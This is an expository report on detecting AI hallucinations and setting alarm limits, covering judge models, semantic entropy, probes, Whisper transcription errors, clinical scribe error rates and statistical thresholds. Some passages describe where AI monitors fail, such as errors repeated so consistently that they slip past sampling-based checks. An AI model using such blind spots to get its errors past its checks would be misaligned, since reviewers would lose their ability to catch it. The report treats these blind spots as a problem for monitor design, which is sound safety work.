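The verdicts can come from a person or a *judge model*, a second language model that reads the evidence and the claim. Judge models have become fairly good at checking claims against a text. In a 2026 benchmark by Chung and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, the best AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in hospital summaries.

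Omissions are much harder to detect. If the record listed a penicillin allergy and the summary did not mention allergies, splitting the summary would yield no claim about them to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness by testing eight judge designs on 500 pairs of clinical notes, which they built to be identical except for one error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. These figures count each tie as half, and guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

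The task is harder still for a monitor in actual use, because it has no correct version of the same note to compare with. When given one note at a time, two of the designs flagged 40 to 42 per cent of notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of complete notes.

It helped to reverse the procedure by first listing the facts in the conversation and then checking whether each one appears in the note. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A version that ran the whole procedure in a single request caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both still missed most omissions, especially when another part of the note repeated the missing fact.

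A human reader is not a reliable substitute. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can delete a false sentence on sight but has to reconstruct an omitted one from memory. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

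### Asking the model again

When no evidence is available, a monitor can still test whether the model answers consistently. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, does this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model writes a main answer with its randomness switched off and several more with it switched on. The method then compares each sentence of the main answer with all the other answers, for example with a model that estimates how likely one text is to contradict another. Sentences that the other answers contradict get a high risk score.

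*Semantic entropy*, which a 2024 paper in *Nature* made widely known, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The monitor asks the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k P(C_k) \ln P(C_k)$$

where $P(C_k)$ is the probability of group $k$, which in the simplest version is its share of the answers. Suppose the model answers ten times how often the patient takes gentamicin. Seven answers mean once daily (some of them say "every 24 hours"), two say three times daily and one says twice daily. Then

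$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. With an alarm limit of 0.5, the monitor would flag this question even if the summary contained the correct answer, because the score measures how much the answers differ, not whether any of them is true.

Grouping answers by meaning can also discard their stated certainty. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" fall into the same group.

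### Errors that the model repeats every time

Now suppose that all ten answers are "three times daily". The entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. This error is plausible because gentamicin schedules with three smaller doses a day are common in medical texts, and a model could have learned that pattern and reproduced it regardless of the record.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question from four open models and separated errors that recurred in every answer from errors that varied. Semantic entropy, used as a risk score, ranked varying errors above correct answers in 82 to 92 per cent of comparisons, but ranked repeated errors above them in only 36 to 54 per cent. The result for repeated errors follows almost by definition, since their entropy is zero and no correct answer can score lower. The trend with model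 size is more worrying, because across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain.

Rewording the question can correct some of these errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two open models general-knowledge questions, each in up to 30 wordings. Many errors disappeared under at least one wording, but typically only about one wording in six or eight produced the correct answer, so a majority vote would have kept the error. Other errors persisted under every wording. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained when the models were allowed to say "I don't know", although results varied widely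 between detectors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of persistent errors, and the other methods corrected almost none.

Long texts add a further problem because a model builds on its own mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model tested to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that began a series, and their semantic entropy was about 30 per cent lower. When a monitor flags one sentence, it should therefore check the sentences after it against evidence, even if their semantic entropy is low.

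A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. But a judge can also accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced itself, and *HalluScan* (2026) warns that judges can hallucinate too. A judge without access to the gentamicin prescription may approve three doses a day because it was trained on the same texts as the first model. Including the prescription in the judge's input lets it check the dose directly.

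### Reading internal states, and what each method costs

A *probe* is the text counterpart of the learned detectors for robots and cars. It is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations on questions with known answers. While the system runs, the probe needs only the activations that the model has already computed. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes ranked repeated errors above correct answers in 75 to 86 per cent of cases. Adding a second model's activations raised this to 81 to 93 per cent. The activations therefore contain some signs of an error even when the model gives the same answer every time.

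*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows how often each of five of these detectors gave a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a correct one, as a percentage, across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | What it needs | Answers to questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
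|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | One answer | 62–68 | 60–68 | 51–56 |
| Probability of the words | Word probabilities | 67–76 | 62–74 | 54–64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Five extra answers | 63–74 | 61–71 | 59–70 |
| Semantic entropy | Five extra answers and probabilities | 59–66 | 51–61 | 52–56 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | Activations and labelled examples | 74–81 | 70–78 | 57–67 |

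None of these methods is accurate enough to be the only check on a clinical summary before its release. Semantic entropy did much worse in the study by Li and colleagues than on the varying errors in the study by Tan and colleagues, probably in part because Li and colleagues included repeated errors and drew only five extra answers. They also used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers as correct or hallucinated, so some labels may be wrong.

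The results may not apply to the strongest current models, which make fewer and different errors. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot read the model's activations, so only the supplier could run a probe.

When methods are similarly accurate, the choice between them often depends on cost. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives five generations as the minimum for sampling methods. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the AI-written notes contained about 37 claims each, so generating five new answers for every claim would take about 185 extra requests per note. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost. Probes avoid this expense, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from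 internal states. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, such a probe scored between 65 and 81 per cent on questions and did at least as well as semantic entropy itself on three of the four models.

### Invented speech in medical transcripts

A scribe's note depends on the transcript, and speech recognition can hallucinate too. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises the best-known figures, which come from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. They ran more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of these hallucinations were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper hallucinated more often for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

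Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech, for which the correct output is no text. It wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0 per cent of 600 music clips and 89.9 per cent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The gap between 1 per cent and 97 per cent comes largely from the choice of recordings, since most speech collections contain only segments with someone talking. Newer systems do better but still make this error. On a set of noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the files.

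If a transcript contains invented words, a judge that compares the note with the transcript will find them supported. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* shows how much the transcript affects the output. A language model turned 327 nursing samples into structured records. An automatic metric found hallucinations in 28 of them when a person had made the transcript, 65 with off-the-shelf speech recognition, and 26 after the speech recogniser had been trained on suitable data.

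A transcript has to be checked against the audio. A simple voice detector can show that nobody was speaking when a transcribed sentence supposedly occurred, which means the sentence contradicts the recording. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such invented text in Whisper's activations. Adjusting the activations cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent for large-v3. Neither method would catch a plausible wrong word. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, "upper right canine" became "upper left canine", which could lead a dentist to the wrong tooth.

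### Errors and omissions in clinical notes

*One note in three* provides the most recent figures for commercial scribes. In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products, producing 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations, and some were recordings with actors as patients. One AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each one. The panel failed to refute at least one proposed error in 31.3 per cent of the notes. The products had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8 per cent.

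The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

The measured error rate depends as much on how strictly the reviewers judge as on how well the scribes perform. On a fifth of the notes, the same model confirmed 9.3 per cent of the proposed errors when told to refute whatever it reasonably could, and 79.0 per cent under a lenient instruction. The share of these notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard. Two clinicians checked small samples and upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates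 in their samples to be genuine errors, which suggests either that 31.3 per cent is a low estimate or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer shows them.

Earlier studies counted other things, so their rates need their denominators:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, 2025 | Doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
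| Taylor and colleagues, 2026 | 31 doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe drafted in their clinics | Accidental omissions in 18% of rated notes |
| Palm and colleagues, 2025 | AI and physician-written notes for the same encounters | Hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes |

The first rate looks much lower than the others because it is per sentence. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, a rate of 1.47 per cent per sentence means that $1 - 0.9853^{20} \approx 26$ per cent of notes contain at least one hallucination. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44 per cent of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The second study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used real patients, but the doctors assessed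 only 4.7 per cent of the notes. The third, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, shows that doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the third study's authors work for a vendor and that the first study also has ties to one.

### Why models guess, and what abstaining costs

Many of these errors occur when a model gives an answer it could have left out. One reason, according to an argument associated with the computer scientist Adam Kalai and colleagues, is that tests reward guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can reliably answer 60 of them. It scores 60 if it leaves the rest blank. Guessing on the other 40 raises its score to about 70, but also produces about 30 false claims. Developers who select the model with the higher score therefore end up with the one that guesses.

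A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points and an abstention earn 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Without a penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the guessing model's score falls to 40, below the cautious model's 60. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should be at least 90 per cent sure before giving one. The rule works only if the model's estimate of $p$ is realistic, and the weak results for stated confidence show that it often is not.

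Training data can also lead a model to produce text when it should produce none. Whisper, a speech-to-text model, was trained mainly on recordings of speech, so few of its training examples had an empty transcript as the correct output. When developers use Whisper's transcripts to train other models, they usually filter out the hallucinations first. Zolkepli argues that the new model then never learns that it is wrong to output a sentence when the audio contains only music.

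Allowing models to abstain reduces persistent confident errors. In the study by Kim and colleagues, these errors accounted for 36 per cent of the questions that the models got wrong. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share fell to 4 per cent, and the models expressed uncertainty on nearly all the questions that made up the difference. A single prompt would achieve a smaller drop, because a question was reclassified if a model expressed doubt in response to any variant of the prompt.

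A model that abstains too often misses real speech, which in a consultation could include a patient's only mention of an allergy. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, produced words for only 7 of the 42 clips of room noise, compared with 26 for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1 per cent of phrases actually spoken, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58.0 per cent of clips with repeated speech.

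Training can ease the trade-off between suppressing invented phrases and transcribing those phrases when they are spoken. Zolkepli trained Whisper on silent clips and on recordings in which a voice actually says the phrases the model tends to invent. The best version output words for 1 of the 42 clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of spoken phrases. It still output words for 47.8 per cent of real recordings without a voice, so a voice detector would still be useful.

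When a model abstains, its output also has to show that it did. If the scribe had left out the inaudible answer about aspirin, the reader could not have known that the doctor had asked. The note "Allergy status inaudible, ask again" avoids both inventing an answer and omitting the question, and following it up takes a few seconds. In industrial plants, there may be no time to ask again, and CISA's guidance warns against relying on language models for safety decisions there at all. The gentamicin summary can also state what is missing, by giving the dose as 300 mg once daily according to the prescription and adding that no kidney result was found in the record.

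## Setting alarm limits

Residuals, semantic entropy, probes and judge models all give a claim a *suspicion score*, which is higher when the claim looks more doubtful. The designer sets an alarm limit, and the monitor flags every claim whose score reaches it. Suppose the scores of correct claims follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of hallucinations follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation.

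| Limit | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |

Moving the limit to reduce false alarms increases missed errors, and vice versa. Reducing both requires a better score. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared two scores on mathematical solutions written by a small language model. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent, the score from a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90 per cent of the wrong solutions, while the score based on the small model's own word probabilities caught about half.

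### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a hallucination, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A million outputs then contain 100 hallucinations and 999,900 correct outputs:

$$100 \times 0.9 = 90 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are true. At ten outputs a second, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms and three true ones an hour.

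Most of the alarms in this example are false because correct outputs are far more common than hallucinations, not because the monitor is bad. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one correct output in 11,000. CISA therefore advises operators of industrial plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. Without that base rate, operators can tell little from a false-alarm rate about how often an alarm will be right.

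### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A *persistence rule* raises an alarm only when, say, three successive outputs exceed the limit. If false alarms are independent in time, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At ten outputs a second, the rule cuts false alarms from 360 an hour to about one every 28 hours.

False alarms are seldom independent, because whatever caused one is often still there a tenth of a second later. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts position errors caused by raindrops, which can be independent from one frame to the next, with those caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which recur as long as the car is in view. If each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another at the next output, the 360 flagged outputs an hour come in about 72 bursts, 46 of which last at least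 three outputs. The persistence rule therefore removes only about a third of the bursts.

Hospital data fall between these two cases. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), delaying alarms by 14 seconds cut false alarms in one intensive care unit by 50 per cent, and delaying them by 19 seconds cut false alarms by 67 per cent. These reductions are worthwhile, but far smaller than the ten-thousandfold reduction that independence would give.

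The persistence rule also misses more hallucinations. One that lasts for only one or two outputs never triggers it. If the monitor catches each output independently with probability 0.9, a hallucination that lasts for exactly three outputs triggers the rule in 0.9³ = 73 per cent of cases, whereas a single-alarm rule would catch at least one of the three almost every time. Waiting for two more outputs also adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on alarms for business processes, recommends tuning the limit and the number of repetitions together, since a longer wait can make a lower limit practical.

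Correlated noise can make the calculated false-alarm rate too high or too low. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) gives an example in which a satellite-navigation receiver has raised no alert in 100 samples. Its chance of a false alert at the next sample was less than a sixth of what the formula for independent noise gives, presumably because slowly changing noise that has stayed within the limit tends to remain there. Instead of using this formula, *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) simulates the fault-free system for a long time at many different limits, counts the alarms, and picks the limit that gives the desired rate.

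### Limits from calibration data

A *conformal p-value* replaces assumptions about the shape of the scores with a set of real examples. The designer collects $n$ claims known to be correct and records their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new claim with score $s$, the monitor computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s}{n + 1}$$

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new claim's score, then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. A monitor that flags claims with $p \le 0.01$ would not flag this claim.

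The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new claim is correct and behaves like the calibration claims, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the scores are sorted. Its $p$ is at most 0.01 only if its score is among the ten highest of 1,000, which has probability 10/1000. In general, a correct claim has $p \le \alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores. The guarantee holds even with a poor scoring method, but the monitor then misses more hallucinations.

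A p-value is not the probability that the claim is correct. In the base-rate example, a monitor that flags every claim with $p \le 0.01$ has the stated false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of the claims it flags are correct.

With 999 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1000, however far a claim's score exceeds the calibration scores. A limit of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 cases. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/6. It could not set a 10 per cent limit and used 50 per cent instead.

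A million cases is only the minimum for a one-in-a-million limit, because the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, and a monitor uses just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the actual false-alarm rate varies between sets. With 999 cases and a limit of 1 per cent, the rate is between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of sets. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the alarm threshold depends on the single highest score, and about one set in seven gives more than twice the intended rate. The same proportion of sets does so with 999,999 cases and a one-in-a-million limit. The designer would need about 100 million cases to keep the typical deviation to a tenth of that limit.

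A designer can instead require the limit to hold for, say, 90 per cent of calibration sets. In an example from Bates and colleagues with 1,000 cases, this raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038, so the monitor flags fewer claims. When Schirmer and colleagues tried both guarantees on the mathematical solutions, both kept false alarms at or below the target, but the stricter one caught fewer wrong solutions.

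A perception model produces a million outputs in 28 hours of driving, but many are near-duplicates showing the same few roads and vehicles, so they hold far less information than a million separate situations. Somebody also has to check that the outputs are correct. If one output in 10,000 is a hallucination, a million unchecked outputs would include about 100. If these have the highest scores, a new hallucination that scores lower than they do gets a p-value of at least 0.0001, and a one-in-a-million limit misses it. Very low false-alarm rates are therefore more realistic where physics sets a hard limit.

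### When live data differ from the calibration data

The rank argument requires *exchangeability*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally explains this as the condition that a sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Calibration and live scores meet this condition if only chance decided which claims ended up in which group. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but the condition also allows some kinds of dependence.

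Seasons, new sensors and software updates can all make an alarm limit unreliable. If the residuals follow a normal distribution and their scatter doubles in winter, a limit that flagged 1 per cent of correct claims in summer will flag about 20 per cent. If the scatter halves instead, false alarms almost disappear, but so do many detections. This is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alarms.

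Updating the limit with recent data helps if those data exclude failures. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* updated its limit only after the robot succeeded. On one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 94 per cent of failing runs and raised false alarms in 8 per cent of successful ones. A version that updated after every run flagged only 29 per cent of failures, because their high scores pushed the limit up. The first version still raised false alarms in 19 to 37 per cent of successful runs when several conditions drifted at once.

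Different types of claim also need separate calibration sets. Estimates of a distant pedestrian's speed scatter more than estimates of the range to the car ahead, so a shared limit flags too many speeds and too few ranges. In Bahi and Masrur's simulated grid, a shared set met its overall 5 per cent target, but the rates for individual claim types ranged from 0.6 to 26 per cent. Separate sets require more data because each one needs enough cases to set its own limit.

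### Testing several claims at once

If a monitor tests five correct claims independently at a limit of 5 per cent each, it raises at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23$ per cent of cases. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* adjusts for this. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th a limit of $q \times i/m$. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags the corresponding claim and all those before it.

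Suppose an AI at a waterworks issues five claims at the same moment, and the designer chooses $q = 0.05$:

| Claim | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Pump power | 0.024 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Basin level in an hour | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Valve position | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Water temperature | 0.62 | 0.05 | No | No |

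The monitor flags the pump power, even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because the basin level comes later in the order and is within its own limit. A plain 5 per cent limit for every claim would have flagged four claims. Dividing that limit by five, the strictest common correction, would have flagged only the inflow.

The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged claims that are correct. This does not solve the base-rate problem, because the average includes sets of claims that raise no alarm, which count as zero. Suppose only five of 10,000 sets of five claims contain a hallucination. With $q = 0.05$, the procedure may raise false alarms in up to about 500 of the other sets. The false discovery rate would then be within its limit even though about 99 per cent of the alarms would be false.

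Claims that share a calibration set have related p-values, because one unusually high calibration score raises them all. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate in this case if the correct claims are independent of each other and of the calibration data. But Fisher's method, a common way to pool p-values into a single test, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent when there are three times as many test cases as calibration cases.

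However, inflow, pump power and basin level are not independent, because the same water links them. A stricter version of the procedure allows any form of dependence by dividing every limit by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is 2.28 for five claims. In the example, it flags only the inflow. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses this version to combine several scores for one language-model answer, such as semantic entropy and the similarity of repeated answers. Those scores are closely related because they all come from the same samples.

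### Slow drift and the choice of method

*Fixed limits* come from equipment or procedures and need no data. A reading that hovers around such a limit can switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. The chemical plant simulated in *OperAItor* (2026) prevents this with *hysteresis*, meaning an alarm clears only after the value has fallen a set distance below the limit. For example, an alarm set at a basin level of 3.0 metres might stay on until the level falls below 2.9 metres.

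*Gaussian limits* are set at a number of standard deviations, on the assumption that correct claims produce normally distributed residuals. They can reach very low false-alarm rates with little data, but only if the assumption holds far from the centre of the distribution, where data are scarce. If one reading in 50 comes from conditions with three times the usual scatter, a limit designed for one false alarm in 100,000 (4.4 standard deviations) produces about 280 times as many. Gaussian limits can also produce too few false alarms. In the grid study, one designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flagged only 0.9 per cent of correct claims.

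Very strict limits also hide small, lasting faults. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second. Keeping purely random alerts to one every ten days requires a limit of about 6.8 standard deviations. With that limit, a fault that permanently shifts one channel by two standard deviations would trigger an alert only about once every two weeks.

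A *cumulative test* finds such faults by adding up small deviations. The usual form is CUSUM, the running sum $S$ in Mousist's monitor for satellite images. At each check, CUSUM subtracts an allowance $k$ (0.25 in that monitor) so that ordinary scatter does not build up. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of checks until a false alarm. The designer raises the limit on $S$ until that average is large enough.

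Suppose the waterworks monitor checks the inflow once a minute, with $k = 0.5$ and an alarm when $S$ exceeds 5. If the residuals are normal and independent, a false alarm occurs about every 940 minutes. When the AI's estimate has drifted one standard deviation (about 1.07 m³/h) too high, this cumulative test detects the drift in about 10 minutes on average, compared with about 52 minutes for a limit on single residuals with the same false-alarm rate. The single limit is better for a sudden error of five standard deviations, which it catches at the first check in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a cumulative test that starts from zero. A monitor can run both tests, but this adds their false alarms together.

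Correlated errors are especially harmful here because they add up as a real drift would. If each error retains 80 per cent of the previous one, the sum of many errors has nine times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that an unadjusted test on correlated data could end up raising an alarm every time. One remedy is to scale the limit with this larger variance.

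| Method | Basis of the limit | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equipment or procedure | Impossible values | Passes false values within the range |
| Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation | Well-understood instrument noise | Wrong rate if extreme errors are more or less common than assumed |
| Conformal | Scores of known correct claims | Learned scores of unknown shape | Needs many checked cases that resemble live use |
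| Cumulative | Average time between false alarms | Small, lasting errors | Slow for sudden errors; sensitive to correlation |

Even a low false-alarm rate per check can add up over a long run. At one false alarm per million independent checks and ten checks a second, a ten-hour run has a 30 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead bounds the chance of any false alarm over the whole run. If the monitor restarts after each alarm, later false alarms matter too, and *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) describes a criterion that covers them all. If the criterion allows one false alarm a day, the tenth occurs on day ten or later on average.

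### Choosing a limit from costs

None of these methods determines how many false alarms are acceptable. That depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. Let a second, stricter limit for the monitor in the base-rate example catch 70 per cent of hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. For a million outputs, the options are:

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
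|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | fewer than 14 false alarms |
| Strict limit | 30 | 1,000 | 14 to 450 false alarms |
| Loose limit | 10 | 9,999 | more than 450 false alarms |

The last boundary comes from comparing the two limits. The loose one avoids 20 more misses but causes 8,999 more false alarms, or about 450 for each extra miss avoided. A designer can use the table without knowing exactly how much worse an injury is than a false alarm, because any ratio between 14 and 450 leads to the same choice. Alarms can be worth having even when more than 99 per cent of them are false, if a miss is bad enough.

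For a single claim, the rule for when a model should abstain also determines when the monitor should raise an alarm. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any claim with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being false.

Both calculations assume that an alarm prevents the harm, which is often only partly true. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of alarms for simulated robot arms that stop and start again after each alarm. An alarm in a failing run saves the time that the robot would have wasted, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary reset and a new attempt. In one setting, 13.7 per cent of runs failed. A monitor for lack of progress caught 88 per cent of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so it saved little time. It was worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below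 1.01 per cent. The designers had aimed for 5 per cent on validation data, and the actual rate on new data was 7.25 per cent, so using the monitor was worse than ignoring it. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would have been only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

These break-even rates are low because every failure in the study was a timeout, which wasted some time but damaged nothing. If a miss can injure someone, the break-even rate is much higher. More generally, accuracy measures were a poor guide to whether the monitors were worth using. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five common measures of detection and timing gave 75 results, of which 61 were favourable to the monitors. But there was no clear evidence in any of the 15 combinations that acting on the alarms reduced total losses compared with never intervening.

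### What frequent false alarms do to operators

When a person handles the alarms, each false one also makes the next less effective. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites estimates that 85 to 99 per cent of alarms there are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff may hear up to 1,000 device alarms in a shift. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that nurses spend 35 per cent of their working hours reacting to alarms. By comparison, the monitor in the base-rate example would raise 4,320 false alarms in a 12-hour shift.

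*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of studies, reports that staff come to mistrust alarms, respond later, and turn the volume down or switch alarms off. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes deliberate dismissal as less dangerous than *conditioned inattention*, in which staff assume without thinking that an alarm is harmless. The effects on staff themselves are less certain. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75 to 79 per cent of nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms, but one study in the earlier review found no significant link with burnout.

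The figure of 85 to 99 per cent includes both false readings and correct ones that required no action. A better sensor helps only with the false readings. Hospital alarms mostly come from simple limits on vital signs, so the exact numbers may not apply to an AI monitor, but people will probably react to a stream of useless alarms in the same way.

Better settings can remove many alarms. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found that lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90 to 88 per cent and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds would have cut alarms by 62 per cent. This figure includes true alarms, so it does not show how many useful warnings would have come late or not at all. A tenth of the patients caused over half the alarms, which suggests adjusting the limits for those patients before loosening them for everyone. Under CISA's example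 requirements for an industrial AI system, erroneous alarms should be rare and alarms should come with enough context to act on.

Alarm fatigue can reverse the choice between two limits. In the cost example, the strict limit detects 70 per cent of hallucinations and the loose one detects 90 per cent, but the loose one raises about ten times as many alarms. Suppose operators respond to 95 per cent of alarms under the strict limit and only half under the loose one. They then respond to 66.5 per cent of hallucinations (0.70 × 0.95) under the strict limit and 45 per cent (0.90 × 0.50) under the loose one. The strict limit is now the better choice, however harmful a miss is.

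## Telling a hallucination from a rare but real event

Suppose the inflow at the waterworks has never exceeded 118 m³/h, and the AI now reports 130. An alarm limit based on past data flags this report whether the AI has made an error or the inflow has really reached 130. A *valid edge case* is a rare situation that is reported correctly but looks like an error. Rejecting one can do more harm than accepting a hallucination, because floods, fires and failing reactors produce readings never seen in normal operation.

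### Three questions behind one alarm

An alarm may mean that the input is unusual, that the output is wrong, or that the system is outside its *operating domain*, the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a separate monitor for each of these problems and tested all three on a model that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

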